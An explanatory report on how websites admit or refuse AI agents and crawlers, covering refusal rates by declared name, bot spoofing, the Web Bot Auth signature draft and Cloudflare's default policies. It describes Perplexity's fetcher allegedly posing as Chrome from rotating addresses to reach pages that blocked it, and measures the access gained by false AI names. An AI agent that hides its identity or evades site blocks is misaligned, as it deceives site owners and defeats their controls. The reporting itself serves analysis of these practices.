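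The measured dividend for AI names was 61% of refusals from the university network and 69% from the home line. In the invented example, lying gains an agent access to 153 sites in 1,000, or about 15% of all sites. That is within the range of the researchers' statistical model, in which declaring an AI name raises the chance of refusal by 8.3 to 18.1 percentage points.

A browsing agent usually runs a complete browser, so at first the name it gives may be the only sign that it is an agent. In the researchers' test of 1,028 sites, 19.3% of those that served a full copy of Chrome refused the same browser solely because it called itself ChatGPT-User.

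The tests covered only pages that a visitor can open without logging in. Giving a false name may help an agent less at a checkout, because by then the site has had time to track how the visitor moves and types.

### Honest names and unproven ones

The researchers' program called itself ChatGPT-User but ran on their own machines, at addresses that OpenAI does not list, so a site that checked the address was right to turn it away as an impostor. The 21.2% figure therefore probably overstates how often sites turn away OpenAI's own fetcher.

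Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's real fetcher to open 180 pages that sites had refused to show the researchers' own program when it called itself "Claude-User". The real fetcher received 77% of them. It declined to open another 14% because of robots.txt or some other opt-out, and sites blocked only 2%. Much of the refusal therefore happens because the visitor can't prove its identity. The test covered only one company's fetcher, which differed from the researchers' program in its software as well as its address, but the difference in access is too large to dismiss.

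Anthropic, then, loses little access by being honest. Chen and colleagues conclude that honesty greatly reduces access for everyone without a published address range, including people who build agents on open-source frameworks. Their figures support this only in part. Such an agent doesn't need to use OpenAI's name, and under its own name it might be refused about as rarely as the invented bot, which 5.7% of sites refused. But a developer who keeps a common tool's default name is also being honest, and 23.1% of sites refused python-requests. A new name may avoid most refusals only until CDNs add it to their lists. Cryptographic signatures, which Chen and colleagues favour, would let a small operator prove its name without owning any addresses.

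### How often bots use false names

Site owners have good reason to doubt a bot's stated name when it hasn't been verified. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) examines two weeks of requests that claimed to come from 16 AI crawlers and fetchers, and classes 5.7% of them as fake. For ChatGPT-User, it counted about 2 million fake requests a day and 10.1 million genuine ones, so about one in six requests under that name was fake.

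DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) gives much lower rates for early 2026. PerplexityBot had the highest share of fakes, at about 2.4% of requests under its name. Impostors used the name Meta-ExternalAgent most often, with 16.4 million fake requests, followed by ChatGPT-User with 7.9 million. The two vendors protect different customers and measured different months. They may also count fakes differently, since a genuine request from an address that OpenAI has not yet listed looks just like an imitation. Neither rate describes the web as a whole, but ChatGPT-User ranks high among the names impostors use in both vendors' data.

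When DataDome sent requests under false AI names to roughly 700,000 popular sites, most of them served the page. Chen and colleagues found that 74% of the sites they tested gave a bot falsely calling itself ChatGPT-User the same page as Chrome. Sites treat an impostor much like an honest operator that cannot prove its identity, because they either admit both without checking or refuse both for lack of proof.

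### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI company whose chatbot answers questions using web pages, of switching its bots' names when websites refused them. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity still obtained their content after they had disallowed its bots in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared names, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

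Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes a test of Perplexity's crawlers. The company bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in their robots.txt files and added rules that blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When it then asked Perplexity's chatbot about the sites, the answers included details of their content.

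According to Cloudflare, Perplexity first requested pages under its own name. When that failed, it sent requests labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac. Cloudflare said these requests came from addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched between networks. It estimated 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million declared ones. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

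Perplexity rejected the attribution, arguing that Cloudflare might have mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a service that rents out browsers in the cloud, for Perplexity's own, according to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, about 1% of what Cloudflare had counted. It also suggested that Cloudflare might have wanted publicity.

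Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt. The company also defended itself on principle, arguing that a site that would show a page to a person should also show it to a bot acting for that person. It added that Cloudflare could not tell such requests from malicious scraping. Montti, writing in Search Engine Journal, thought Perplexity made a strong case.

The dispute over volume is hard to settle from outside. Chrome's name on a request doesn't show who sent it, and Cloudflare linked the requests to Perplexity through network signals and machine learning that others cannot check. The test domains are better evidence, because few other visitors could have known they existed. Perplexity's occasional use of BrowserBase might explain those visits, but then Perplexity would still have reached closed pages through a service that did not give its name. The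 argument that a person's assistant may go wherever the person may doesn't justify this anonymity, because the assistant can still say whose assistant it is. Amazon later made a similar complaint about Comet, Perplexity's browser, in a lawsuit. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), the case depended on the decision not to disclose that an AI agent was active.

### Named bots that ignore robots.txt

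Cloudflare cited OpenAI as an example of good behavior. In the same test, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped, and no other bot came in its place. Four months later, in December 2025, OpenAI deleted its promise that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). OpenAI's documentation now says that the rules "may not apply" because a user has asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same view of Perplexity-User, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey robots.txt.

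ChatGPT-User still gives its name, so a bot can identify itself honestly while disregarding a site owner's wishes. Crawlers did better in an older study cited by *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), in which those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, all respected robots.txt.

Recent measurements of compliance seem to contradict each other:

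| Source of the data | Period | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TollBit | April to June 2025 | AI bots' requests that bypassed robots.txt | 13.26% |
| TollBit | October to December 2025 | AI bots' requests that bypassed robots.txt | 30% |
| TollBit | First half of 2026 | Identified AI page fetchers that reached closed pages on European sites | About 15% |
| Known Agents | Copy from August 2026 | How often bots of all kinds followed robots.txt | 98.5% |

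TollBit sells content licensing and bot monitoring. The spring 2025 figure comes from its *State of the AI Bots* (2025). Digiday reported the figure for the end of that year, when ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 42%. The 2026 figure covers only page fetchers in Europe, so it doesn't show that compliance has improved since. TollBit also counts every visit to a closed page as a bypass, including visits by bots whose operators openly say that the file doesn't bind them.

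Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* covers all kinds of bots and draws on more than 5,000 websites. Conventional search crawlers and SEO bots make up over 40% of that bot traffic, and the fetchers that answer users' questions make up 3.8%. The overall compliance rate could be above 96% even if all of those fetchers ignored robots.txt.

Both datasets can also make obscure bots look better than they are. PPC Land points out that a bot cannot break a rule that no site has written for it, and only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. ChatGPT-User's poor record is visible partly because the bot identifies itself, while a bot that poses as Chrome may not be counted at all.

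### How refusals change the meaning of silence

An honest agent that is refused access can either accept this or stop giving its name. If enough harmless agents stop giving their names, they will make up a larger share of undeclared agents, and a missing name will be weaker evidence of malice.

Suppose 1,100 agents visit a shop in a day, of which 1,000 are harmless and 100 harmful, and all the harmful ones hide what they are. If one in ten harmless agents also hides, 100 harmless and 100 harmful agents are undeclared, and a shop that treats every undeclared agent as harmful is right half the time. Now suppose that refusals lead half of the harmless agents to hide. There are then 500 harmless and 100 harmful agents undeclared, and the shop is right only one time in six, although the harmful agents have not changed. In the first case a harmful agent is ten times as likely to hide as a harmless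 one, and in the second only twice as likely. If all the harmless agents hid, the shop could not use hiding to tell harmful agents from harmless ones.

Nobody has yet counted how many operators dropped their agents' names because of refusals. Chen and colleagues see the spoofing dividend as the incentive behind the switch that Cloudflare observed, but that is one disputed case. The undeclared group also contains many harmless agents that never dropped a name and just kept their browser's default name. Large AI companies have the opposite incentive, because websites admit their fetchers when the names can be verified. A missing name may therefore be better evidence of where an agent runs, or how small its operator is, than of what it intends.

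A false name is better evidence of bad intent than a missing one. A bot may send Chrome's name only because that is its default setting, but nobody sends the name of Meta's crawler or changes networks after every block by accident. Some deliberate disguises are still harmless, including that of Chen and colleagues' own program, which visited thousands of sites under other companies' names.

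## What can a signed identity prove?

A large AI company can prove its bot's name by publishing the IP addresses the bot uses, but most smaller operators cannot. With Web Bot Auth, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing as a standard, the bot instead adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, and the site checks the signature against a key that the operator has published.

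### Keys and signatures

The operator first generates a key pair, two long numbers that belong together. It keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. Software can combine the private key with any text to produce a signature, a string of characters that matches only that text. Anyone can use the public key to check whether a signature matches a text, but not to produce a new signature. If the two match, someone with the private key signed exactly that text.

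A password would be simpler, but the site would have to know it too. A bot would have to agree on a secret with every website it visits, as Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. A public key needs no such agreement because it cannot be used to create signatures.

The operator lists its public keys in a file called a key directory, at a fixed location on its own domain. A site fetches the file over an encrypted connection, which confirms that it came from that domain. To replace a key, the operator lists the new one beside the old one for a while, then removes the old one. The directory's address stays the same, so sites still recognise the bot.

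### One signed request

Suppose a fan asks an AI agent to look up a concert at tickets.example, and the company that runs the agent owns the domain helper.example. In simplified form, the agent's request looks like this:

| Part of the request | Content | Does the signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Site | tickets.example | Yes |
| Page | /concerts/1207 | Only if the operator chooses |
| User-Agent | Chrome on a Mac | Only if the operator chooses |
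| Signature-Agent | helper.example | Yes |
| Signature-Input | List of the covered parts; signed at 10:00:00; expires at 10:01:00; key K7 | Yes |
| Signature | A long string of characters | This is the signature |

The agent's software writes the covered parts as a short text, signs it with the private key and adds the last three lines to the request. Some agents need to send Chrome's User-Agent string for pages to display properly, and they can still do so because the signature identifies them.

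The ticket seller, or a CDN acting for it, then checks the request:

1. It reads the Signature-Agent line, which names helper.example. So far this is only a claim, and the draft forbids sites to base any rule on it.
2. It fetches the key directory from helper.example, unless it already has a recent copy.
3. It finds key K7 in the directory. (Real key names are codes computed from the keys themselves.)
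4. It writes out the covered parts of the request it received and tests whether the signature fits them.
5. It checks that the signature has not expired.

An impostor who names helper.example but signs with another key fails at the third step, because the directory doesn't list that key. Someone who copies the signature into a request to a different shop fails at the fourth step, because the site's name has changed. If the directory is down, the seller can't complete the check, and Meunier and Major advise treating the request as unverified rather than false.

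A site that stores many operators' keys has to record which directory each came from. Otherwise a ticket hoarder could publish a key at hoarder.example, wait for the site to store it, and then use it to sign requests that name helper.example. The site would find a stored key that verifies the signature and attribute the requests to the wrong company. The draft therefore requires sites to look up the key and the directory's address as a pair.

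A person could also copy someone else's public key into their own directory, a risk Jonathan Hoyland raised at a working-group meeting in November 2025, according to IETF minutes (2025). The copier still couldn't sign anything without the matching private key, so the draft recommends that the directory carry a signature from each key it lists.

### Comparison with address lists and reverse DNS

The older checks work well for crawlers. Radware's *Not All AI Traffic Is Created Equal* still describes Google's address and reverse DNS checks as the gold standard. They suit Google because it controls its own addresses.

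A small operator usually rents servers from a cloud provider. It can publish the addresses it uses, but they belong to the provider, and little connects them to the operator. Meunier and Major add that buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and that the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

A signature works from any address, so the operator can change cloud providers without losing its identity. A site can also tell apart two bots that share an address. Because the signature is part of the request, it still works after passing through a CDN, as long as the CDN leaves the signed parts alone. However, the bot has to sign its requests, and the site has to fetch keys and check the signatures. At the November 2025 meeting, Brian Campbell suggested mutual TLS, in which a client proves its identity while opening the connection,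 as an approach with less overhead. Meunier and Major put the signature in the request instead so that sites would not have to change how they handle connections.

Address checks are harder than signatures to defeat by copying a request. Someone who obtains a signed request may be able to resend it, but can't easily send it from one of Google's addresses and receive the reply. Rijo reports that Google advises sites to keep using address and reverse DNS checks by default and to treat signatures as a supplement.

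### A draft already in use

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 and added signatures to its verified-bots program that July. The IETF approved a working group in October. The IETF's *WG Action*, the announcement that formed the group, lists protection against impersonation, for both bots and sites, as one of the group's aims. At the group's meeting on 4 November, Campbell, Eric Rescorla and Martin Thomson objected to the documents and asked the group to define the problem and use cases first.

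The group adopted the protocol as a working-group draft on 1 September 2026. The draft is a starting point that the group can still change, and the IETF has not approved it as a standard. A companion draft dated 27 October still cites the September version, the first since adoption. The signing method that the protocol uses is more settled, since the IETF published it as RFC 9421 in February 2024. Other details have changed while companies were already using them. Meunier and Major note, for example, that some bots still send the Signature-Agent line in a format that the draft has since replaced.

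OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs some of the requests from Google-Agent and calls its implementation experimental. Amazon signs the browser traffic of Bedrock AgentCore, a service other companies use to run their agents. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same foundation.

Meta joined them without an announcement. Around 12 October 2026, it began signing some requests from its personal agent Muse and its crawler Meta-WebIndexer, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). Muse browses and shops for people from cloud servers, and until then it did not identify itself to the sites it visited. The report relies on observations by Jérôme Segura of DataDome, who inferred from the traffic that this was a test. At the end of the month, Meta's public documentation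 still described only address checks.

Segura saw "a relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta but gave no percentage. DataDome still needs fingerprinting to recognise the rest. Meunier and Major say only that most requests across the web are unsigned, which is unsurprising because people's browsers don't sign requests.

They also say that a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature. That is true of anonymous requests, but not always of requests that claim to come from a named sender. If Meta signed all of Muse's requests and said so publicly, a site could reject any unsigned request that claimed to come from Muse. As long as Meta and Google sign only some of their traffic, an unsigned request in either company's name may be genuine.

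### The Signature Agent Card

A site owner may also want to know what a bot is collecting, how fast it will send requests and whom to contact about a problem. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that operators publish this information in a standard file, the Signature Agent Card. The working group has not adopted the proposal. Their sample card, for an invented bot, includes the following entries, some of which a site could compare with its own logs:

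| Entry | Sample value | What the site's logs could show |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fetcher, meaning that a user started the request | Little, since a crawler can request the same page |
| Follows robots.txt | No | Whether the bot opens closed pages |
| Expected request rate | 10 a second on average, 100 at most | The actual rate on that site |
| Content sought | Cat pictures | Which pages and images the bot requests |
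| Purpose | Search | Little, since the operator uses the data elsewhere |

Guerreiro and colleagues state that each of these entries is the operator's own claim and that sites must not treat it as verified behaviour. The card is still useful when a claim is false. If the sample bot sends 500 requests a second, the site owner can point out that this contradicts the operator's public statement.

The purpose entry describes how the operator intends to use the data it collects, and it applies to the whole service, not to a single user's task. Even if every entry in the card for helper.example is accurate, the ticket seller can't learn from it whether this visit is for two seats or forty.

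An agent could state its purpose in each request instead. Meunier and Major's draft allows it to add a line stating its intent and sign that line. The signature would then prove that the statement came from the key holder and that nobody had altered it, but a hoarder's agent could sign "buying two tickets for a fan" as easily as a fan's agent could. An earlier version had a purpose field in its example, which a later revision removed.

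### Four claims about one visitor

The conclusion that a genuine fan has sent a trustworthy agent combines four claims. When the ticket seller receives a valid signature from helper.example, Web Bot Auth supports only two of them.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A certain key signed the request | The signature |
| A certain operator holds that key | A key directory that the seller has reason to trust |
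| A certain person gave the agent its task | Nothing in Web Bot Auth |
| The task is harmless | Nothing in Web Bot Auth |

A signature proves which key was used, but not who used it or whether an AI agent was involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, just as a program can log in with a person's password.

The seller needs the directory to trace a key to its operator, but the directory only connects the key to a domain. Anybody can register a domain that resembles a well-known company's, publish a key there and send requests with valid signatures. Meunier and Major warn that the directory's address does not establish that its operator is honest or is "the same party everyone knows about". The seller has to learn from another source who owns the domain. Google's documentation, for instance, gives the address its agent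 signs under, and Cloudflare requires operators to register their key directories before it counts their traffic as verified.

Neither the signature nor the directory identifies the end user. Amazon plans keys for individual customers, but for now it signs AgentCore's browser traffic with a key that belongs to the service, so a site sees the same signer whichever customer's agent is visiting. Cloudflare built this arrangement into its "signed agents" category in August 2025. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines them as agents that an end user generally directs but whose platform signs the requests. If a fan and a hoarder both use helper.example, their agents' signatures are equally valid.

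Meunier and Major left this gap on purpose. Their protocol does not authenticate people, and they advise against tying a key to an individual, because sites could use the key to track that person. The protocol doesn't cover delegation either. In one of their examples, Alice's agent opens a page through a remote browser that another company runs, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The site can confirm that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it. Other proposals would tell sites more about the user. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a hashed user ID that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

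Even if the seller knew the user, it would not know whether the task was harmless. Akamai describes Web Bot Auth as verifying a request's origin, not defining trust. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes the same point by comparing a site that uses the new identity systems to someone who will know who is knocking at the front door but not whether to open it. The comparison slightly overstates what the site learns, since on a shared platform it knows only which company's agent is making the request, not which user sent it.

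### Stolen keys

A thief who copies an operator's private key can sign requests that pass every check. The operator's only remedy is to remove the key from its directory. The protocol provides no faster way to warn sites, so each site keeps accepting the key until it next refreshes its copy of the directory. The sample directory in the draft lets sites keep a copy for 24 hours. If helper.example removes a stolen key at noon on Monday, a site that fetched the directory at 11:59 that morning can accept the thief's requests until 11:59 on Tuesday morning.

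Meunier and Major name short-lived signatures as the only measure that acts faster. These limit how long a copied signature can be used, but a thief who has the key can keep making new ones. Storing the directory for a shorter time would help more, though it would have to be fetched more often.

The operator also needs to protect its domain, because whoever controls the directory decides which keys are accepted. An attacker who takes over helper.example's web server could add their own key without stealing one of the operator's.

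### Replayed requests

An attacker can also misuse a signature without the key. Hoyland and Patton explain in *Replay attacks on HTTP Signatures* that anyone who sees a bot's request can extract everything the signature covers and, under certain conditions, send it again. Encryption hides requests from outsiders in transit, but the CDN and the site's own servers can read them in full, and careless logging might preserve them.

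Where a copied signature works depends on what it covers. The draft requires a signature to cover the site's name but not the page. In the ticket example, someone could copy the signature from the fan's request for a concert page and attach it to a purchase request. The signature would pass at the same shop until 10:01:00 but fail at any other shop.

Operators can reduce this risk by signing more of the request, including the page address, the type of request and a digest of any data it submits. They can also make signatures expire sooner. The draft recommends no more than 24 hours, and its sample request is valid for about three hours. Cloudflare suggests roughly one minute, because it does not check whether it has seen a signature before. If the period is very short, a bot whose clock is slightly wrong may send signatures that have already expired.

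A site can also require a nonce, a value that the bot uses only once. The site must then record every nonce, refuse repeats, and share the record across all its servers. Otherwise, an attacker could send a copied request to a server with no record of its nonce. This much work makes more sense for a checkout than for a page anyone may read.

### Operators without a reputation

A new operator can create a key pair and publish a directory in an afternoon, without permission. Its signatures will be as valid as Google's. If a site has no prior knowledge of the operator, the signatures show only that later requests with the same identity come from the same party. The draft does not define how that party earns trust.

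Browserbase, which runs browsers for other companies' agents, compares its signed identity to a passport and concedes that its usefulness depends on how many partners accept it. Anthropic's fetcher, for example, gets better access both because sites and CDNs already know the company and because they can verify it. Agent Community criticizes Cloudflare's program as gatekeeping because operators must apply, satisfy its policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic.

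Newcomers would be at some disadvantage even without any such program. An operator with a bad record can abandon its domain and start again under another. Meunier and Major say their protocol does not try to prevent this. If sites trusted every new domain as much as an established one, a blocked ticket hoarder could regain full access for the price of a domain name. A cautious site will therefore limit what any unknown signer may do at first, perhaps letting it read pages but not buy scarce tickets, and honest newcomers will face the same limits as the hoarder.

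## Who decides which automation is legitimate?

A site owner may turn away an agent that proves its identity and does no damage. Suppose a shopper asks an assistant to find the lowest price for a particular kettle. The assistant opens one page at each of three shops, under its real name, and costs each shop a fraction of a cent. The owner of the most expensive shop would still prefer that it hadn't visited, because the visit doesn't benefit the shop, even though the owner has no complaint about the agent's intent, disclosure or behaviour.

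### Good for the site owner

"Good bot" has usually meant a bot that is good for the site owner. Site owners welcomed search crawlers because of an exchange that Lee and Becker summarise as "we crawl you, and you get referrals". Cloudflare no longer requires a verified bot to have a benign purpose, but it still describes bots from the site owner's point of view. Its *New options to manage AI traffic* tells customers that they can keep "the automated traffic that sends readers and revenue back to you". Lee and Becker's definition of the Search class includes the expectation that the site will get readers or fair compensation in return. An agent visits a site to finish a job, often while a person waits, and their definition of the Agent class includes no comparable return for the site.

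Benefit to the site is a reasonable test for a crawler, since nobody is waiting for the page it fetches and the site's owner pays for the bandwidth. The test works badly for the assistant that compares kettle prices. The cheapest shop gains a customer from its visit and the most expensive one loses a sale, so the same agent would pass at one shop and fail at the other because of their prices.

Site owners also want different things, so anyone who sets a default for all of them has to guess their preferences. Lee's *Say it once* contrasts a shop that wants AI companies to crawl and train on everything, so that chatbots recommend its sofas, with a publisher that depends on advertising and wants to appear in search results but stay out of training data.

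### The default that Cloudflare withdrew

On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare announced such a default for new domains, starting on 15 September. It would allow search crawlers everywhere but block training crawlers and agents on pages with ads. Lee and Becker reasoned that an ad shows the owner meant the page for people, so Cloudflare should block bots that might take their place.

Cloudflare revised the plan on 21 August, before it took effect:

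| Visitor to a new domain | Plan of 1 July | Revision of 21 August |
|---|---|---|
| Search crawler | Allow | Allow |
| AI agent | Block on pages with ads | No default block |
| Training crawler | Block on pages with ads | Disallow if the owner says the domain earns money from ads, otherwise allow |
| Crawler that combines search and training | Apply the stricter rule, so block wherever training is blocked | Keep for search if its operator meets four conditions |

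Under the revision, a new customer starts with no blocks. An owner who ticks a box saying that the domain earns money from ads gets a different setting for training, but Lee mentions no change for agents. The default block on agents therefore seems never to have come into force, although July's news reports and Cloudflare's help page *Block AI Bots* describe the original plan. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, noticed the conflict between Cloudflare's documentation and its later announcement, and concluded that the announcement reflects what happens now.

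Site owners can still choose to block agents, either on every page or only on pages with ads. The block also applies to verified agents, because verification alone no longer gives a bot access.

### What each side can say for itself

Site owners can argue that even a perfectly behaved agent costs them money. Imagine a recipe site that earns $10 from ads per thousand pages viewed by people. If 10,000 people a day each read one recipe, it earns $100. If 3,000 of them send assistants instead, and each assistant compares three recipes, the site earns $70 and has to deliver 16,000 pages. None of these assistants has lied or attacked anything, but if enough readers do the same, the site may close, leaving both people and assistants without its recipes.

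The available figures show that sites are losing traffic, but not because of browsing agents. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cloudflare estimate that by mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every reader it sent back. It also cites publishers who report that visits from search have fallen by 70% to 80%, which mostly reflects AI answers on search pages. Neither figure measures what an ad-funded site loses when a reader sends an agent instead of visiting.

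Users can reply that the agent is their tool. A browser also fetches pages for people, and a screen reader conveys them to blind people, yet nobody asks either to prove its worth to the site. For a person who cannot use a mouse, an agent that fills in forms may do a similar job. Bandara and colleagues propose the principle that an agent should have the same access and obligations as the person it represents. If the person would have to pay for a subscription, so would the agent. Sites would limit how fast agents send requests but would not ban them outright.

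An agent is only partly comparable to a screen reader. A screen reader conveys the page, while an agent may condense twenty pages into one sentence, so the person never sees the sites that supplied it. But an ad blocker also deprives the site of income, and most people regard using one as the reader's own business. The principle of equal access would forbid a site only from refusing someone solely because of the tool they use. The site could still require people to log in, or shut them out for other reasons. The two sides disagree about whether a site owner may set terms for the tool as well as for the person.

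### Does robots.txt bind a fetch that a user asked for?

AI companies disagree about this. OpenAI, Perplexity and Google exempt their on-demand fetchers from robots.txt, while Anthropic says that Claude-User obeys it.

The first group can point out that the 1994 robots.txt standard defines robots as programs that traverse many pages by following links. A fetcher that opens one page because someone pasted in its address doesn't fit that definition. The person could open the same page in a browser, which never reads robots.txt.

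This argument weakens as the software makes more of the choices. A user who pastes in a link has picked the page, but when a user asks for a good hotel in Porto, the model picks the pages and may open a dozen. A browsing agent can follow links for an hour, which is close to what the 1994 standard describes. The site owner can't tell these cases apart because only the operator knows what the user typed.

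The wording of a robots.txt rule also matters. A 2015 rule that closes a folder to all robots is little evidence of what its writer would think of an AI assistant, while a rule that closes the whole site to ChatGPT-User by name is almost certainly meant to keep that assistant out. OpenAI may decide that its user's wish outweighs such a rule, but it can't plausibly claim that the owner had crawlers in mind. Because ChatGPT-User still identifies itself, the owner can enforce the rule by blocking it. The owner loses that remedy when an operator ignores the file and also hides its bot's name.

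Even a rule that names a bot may not express the site owner's view. By September 2025, more than 3.8 million domains used a Cloudflare service that writes robots.txt for them, according to a company press release (Cloudflare, 2025). In July 2026, Cloudflare added a line to those files stating that bots may index, excerpt and link to a page, but not reproduce it in full. Cloudflare chose this wording for the owners who had chosen the service. Its newer tool, Bot Preference Sync, ties the file more closely to each customer's settings. Lee explains that when a site's file forbids a crawler but its filter lets the crawler in, some operators take the mismatch as a reason to disregard the file.

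### One crawler with two uses

Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot collect pages for both search and AI training, and many site owners welcome the search use but reject the training. Rijo reports that 17% of sites on Cloudflare block AI training and under 1% block search. For the 17%, "good" and "bad" are both wrong as labels for Googlebot, because these owners object to what Google later does with their pages.

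Cloudflare's July plan would have applied the stricter rule to crawlers used for both search and AI training, so a site that refused training would have disappeared from Google's index. Few owners would accept that. Lee and Becker meant the plan to push operators into running separate crawlers, and Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had already criticised Google for combining the two uses, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*.

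The August revision offered the operators another way out. A mixed crawler keeps its access to a site that disallows training if its operator meets four conditions:

- The crawler respects a "no training" preference in robots.txt.
- Site owners can opt out of AI summaries.
- The operator shows owners which of their pages it made available for training, and how its search service used their content.
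- The operator can show publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's ordinary search results.

Rijo (2026) calls these disclosure conditions in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*. They concern what the operator does after the visit far more than what the crawler does during it. Cloudflare can check some of them from outside, but the operator has to provide the page-by-page account of training.

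On 15 September, Cloudflare labelled the three mixed crawlers "Accountable". Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the label as part of a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. A site owner can now choose "Disallow AI Training", which allows these three in for search and blocks all other training crawlers, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The stricter "Block" setting also blocks the three mixed crawlers, even for search.

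In at least one case, the label was applied before practice matched it. Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honoured training opt-outs in September, but Bing's support for the robots.txt rule was still pending. Microsoft has since set 1 February 2027 as the date for that support. The arrangement also treats companies unevenly. Those that followed Cloudflare's advice to run a separate training crawler have that crawler blocked at the network, while Google, which did not, still gets the page and promises not to train on it.

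*Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* (Moon, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged at the end of October to support a common robots.txt signal for opting out of AI training. One entry would replace separate rules for each company's crawlers. Microsoft says in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* that "these settings govern use of content, not crawl access." Of the four companies, only Anthropic had started to implement the signal by early November.

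Google's version brings back the bundling problem. Google plans to treat the shared signal as an opt-out from Google-Extended, which controls both training and whether the Gemini app may use a site's pages in its answers. A site that only wants to stay out of training could therefore lose its citations in Gemini unless it sets Google-Extended separately. TechRadar notes that Google's documentation describes no way to separate the two uses.

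### The power of a few networks

Between 1 July and 15 September, Cloudflare announced three different treatments of Googlebot for sites that refuse training. Customers could override each one, but the default applies to every customer who never opens the settings page. Most of the refusals that Chen and colleagues measured came from sites behind Cloudflare or Akamai. Lee and Becker call losing trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth", by which they mean that it gives operators a reason to behave. The threat would deter an operator just as much if Cloudflare had wrongly judged that operator.

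Cloudflare's posts are good evidence of what its rules are, but it sells the tools it describes, so its claims about what site owners need are also an argument for its products. It has interests beyond blocking bots, too. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the July plan came with a scheme to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI answer. Cloudflare also runs a platform on which thousands of other operators host automated programs, so its customers include people who run bots as well as people who want to block them. Large companies can negotiate with Cloudflare, while a student with a new crawler has no comparable influence. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google, Shopify and browser makers have backed PACT, a Cloudflare protocol for establishing trust in AI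 agents.

### The gatekeeping objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, fears that internet standards will make this power permanent. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) sets out the group's objection to the IETF's AI Preferences working group, which is designing robots.txt signals about AI uses of content, and to its Web Bot Auth effort.

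Noble grants that AI bots can strain a site or knock it offline, and calls protection against overly aggressive bots a positive goal. In the full text, republished in Techdirt's *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, she worries that if a site can identify every bot, its operators can also refuse anyone they like, including competitors, dissidents and people who haven't paid. If sites admitted only bots on an approved list, they could charge for a place on it. Researchers, archivists and startups that couldn't pay would lose access to pages that anybody may read in a browser. She adds that some countries might make the preference signals legally binding.

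Others had raised the same concern within the IETF. Slides for the November 2025 IETF meeting predicted that sites would use Web Bot Auth to block their "opponents", citing pairs such as Walmart and Amazon, or governments and watchdogs. According to the minutes, Kevin O'Connor told the meeting that he expected the overall effect to be negative. An IETF draft on end users' interests warns that signals designed for content hosts can quietly restrict access and discourage lawful uses.

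Supporters of the work reply that without it the web would become more closed. According to de Vries's account of the AI Preferences group, its rationale is that publishers who can't trust crawlers to follow their preferences block IP addresses instead, which is blunter. The preference signals don't block crawlers, and CADE's *IETF tackles AI scraping with new standards* points out that compliance is voluntary unless a law requires it. Voluntary compliance answers only part of Noble's point, since she also fears such a law. Martin Thomson, who had criticised the early Web Bot Auth documents, described the problem as one of reputation. A site that recognises a well-behaved bot can offer it better service than it gives to bots it doesn't recognise.

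The angriest replies came from Techdirt's readers. One argued that small sites are closing under the load from AI bots, and that a closed site is worse for research and free speech than one that blocks bots. Someone who runs Techdirt answered that the site takes no real steps against AI scrapers and has seen no such load. Another reader thought this was because Techdirt serves short pages of plain text. These are anecdotes, and the load probably varies a great deal with what a site publishes. A more constructive reader, borrowing from European privacy law, proposed that a bot could lawfully ignore robots.txt if it had a legitimate interest, such as research, and linked to a page explaining who runs it, on what basis, and how to complain.

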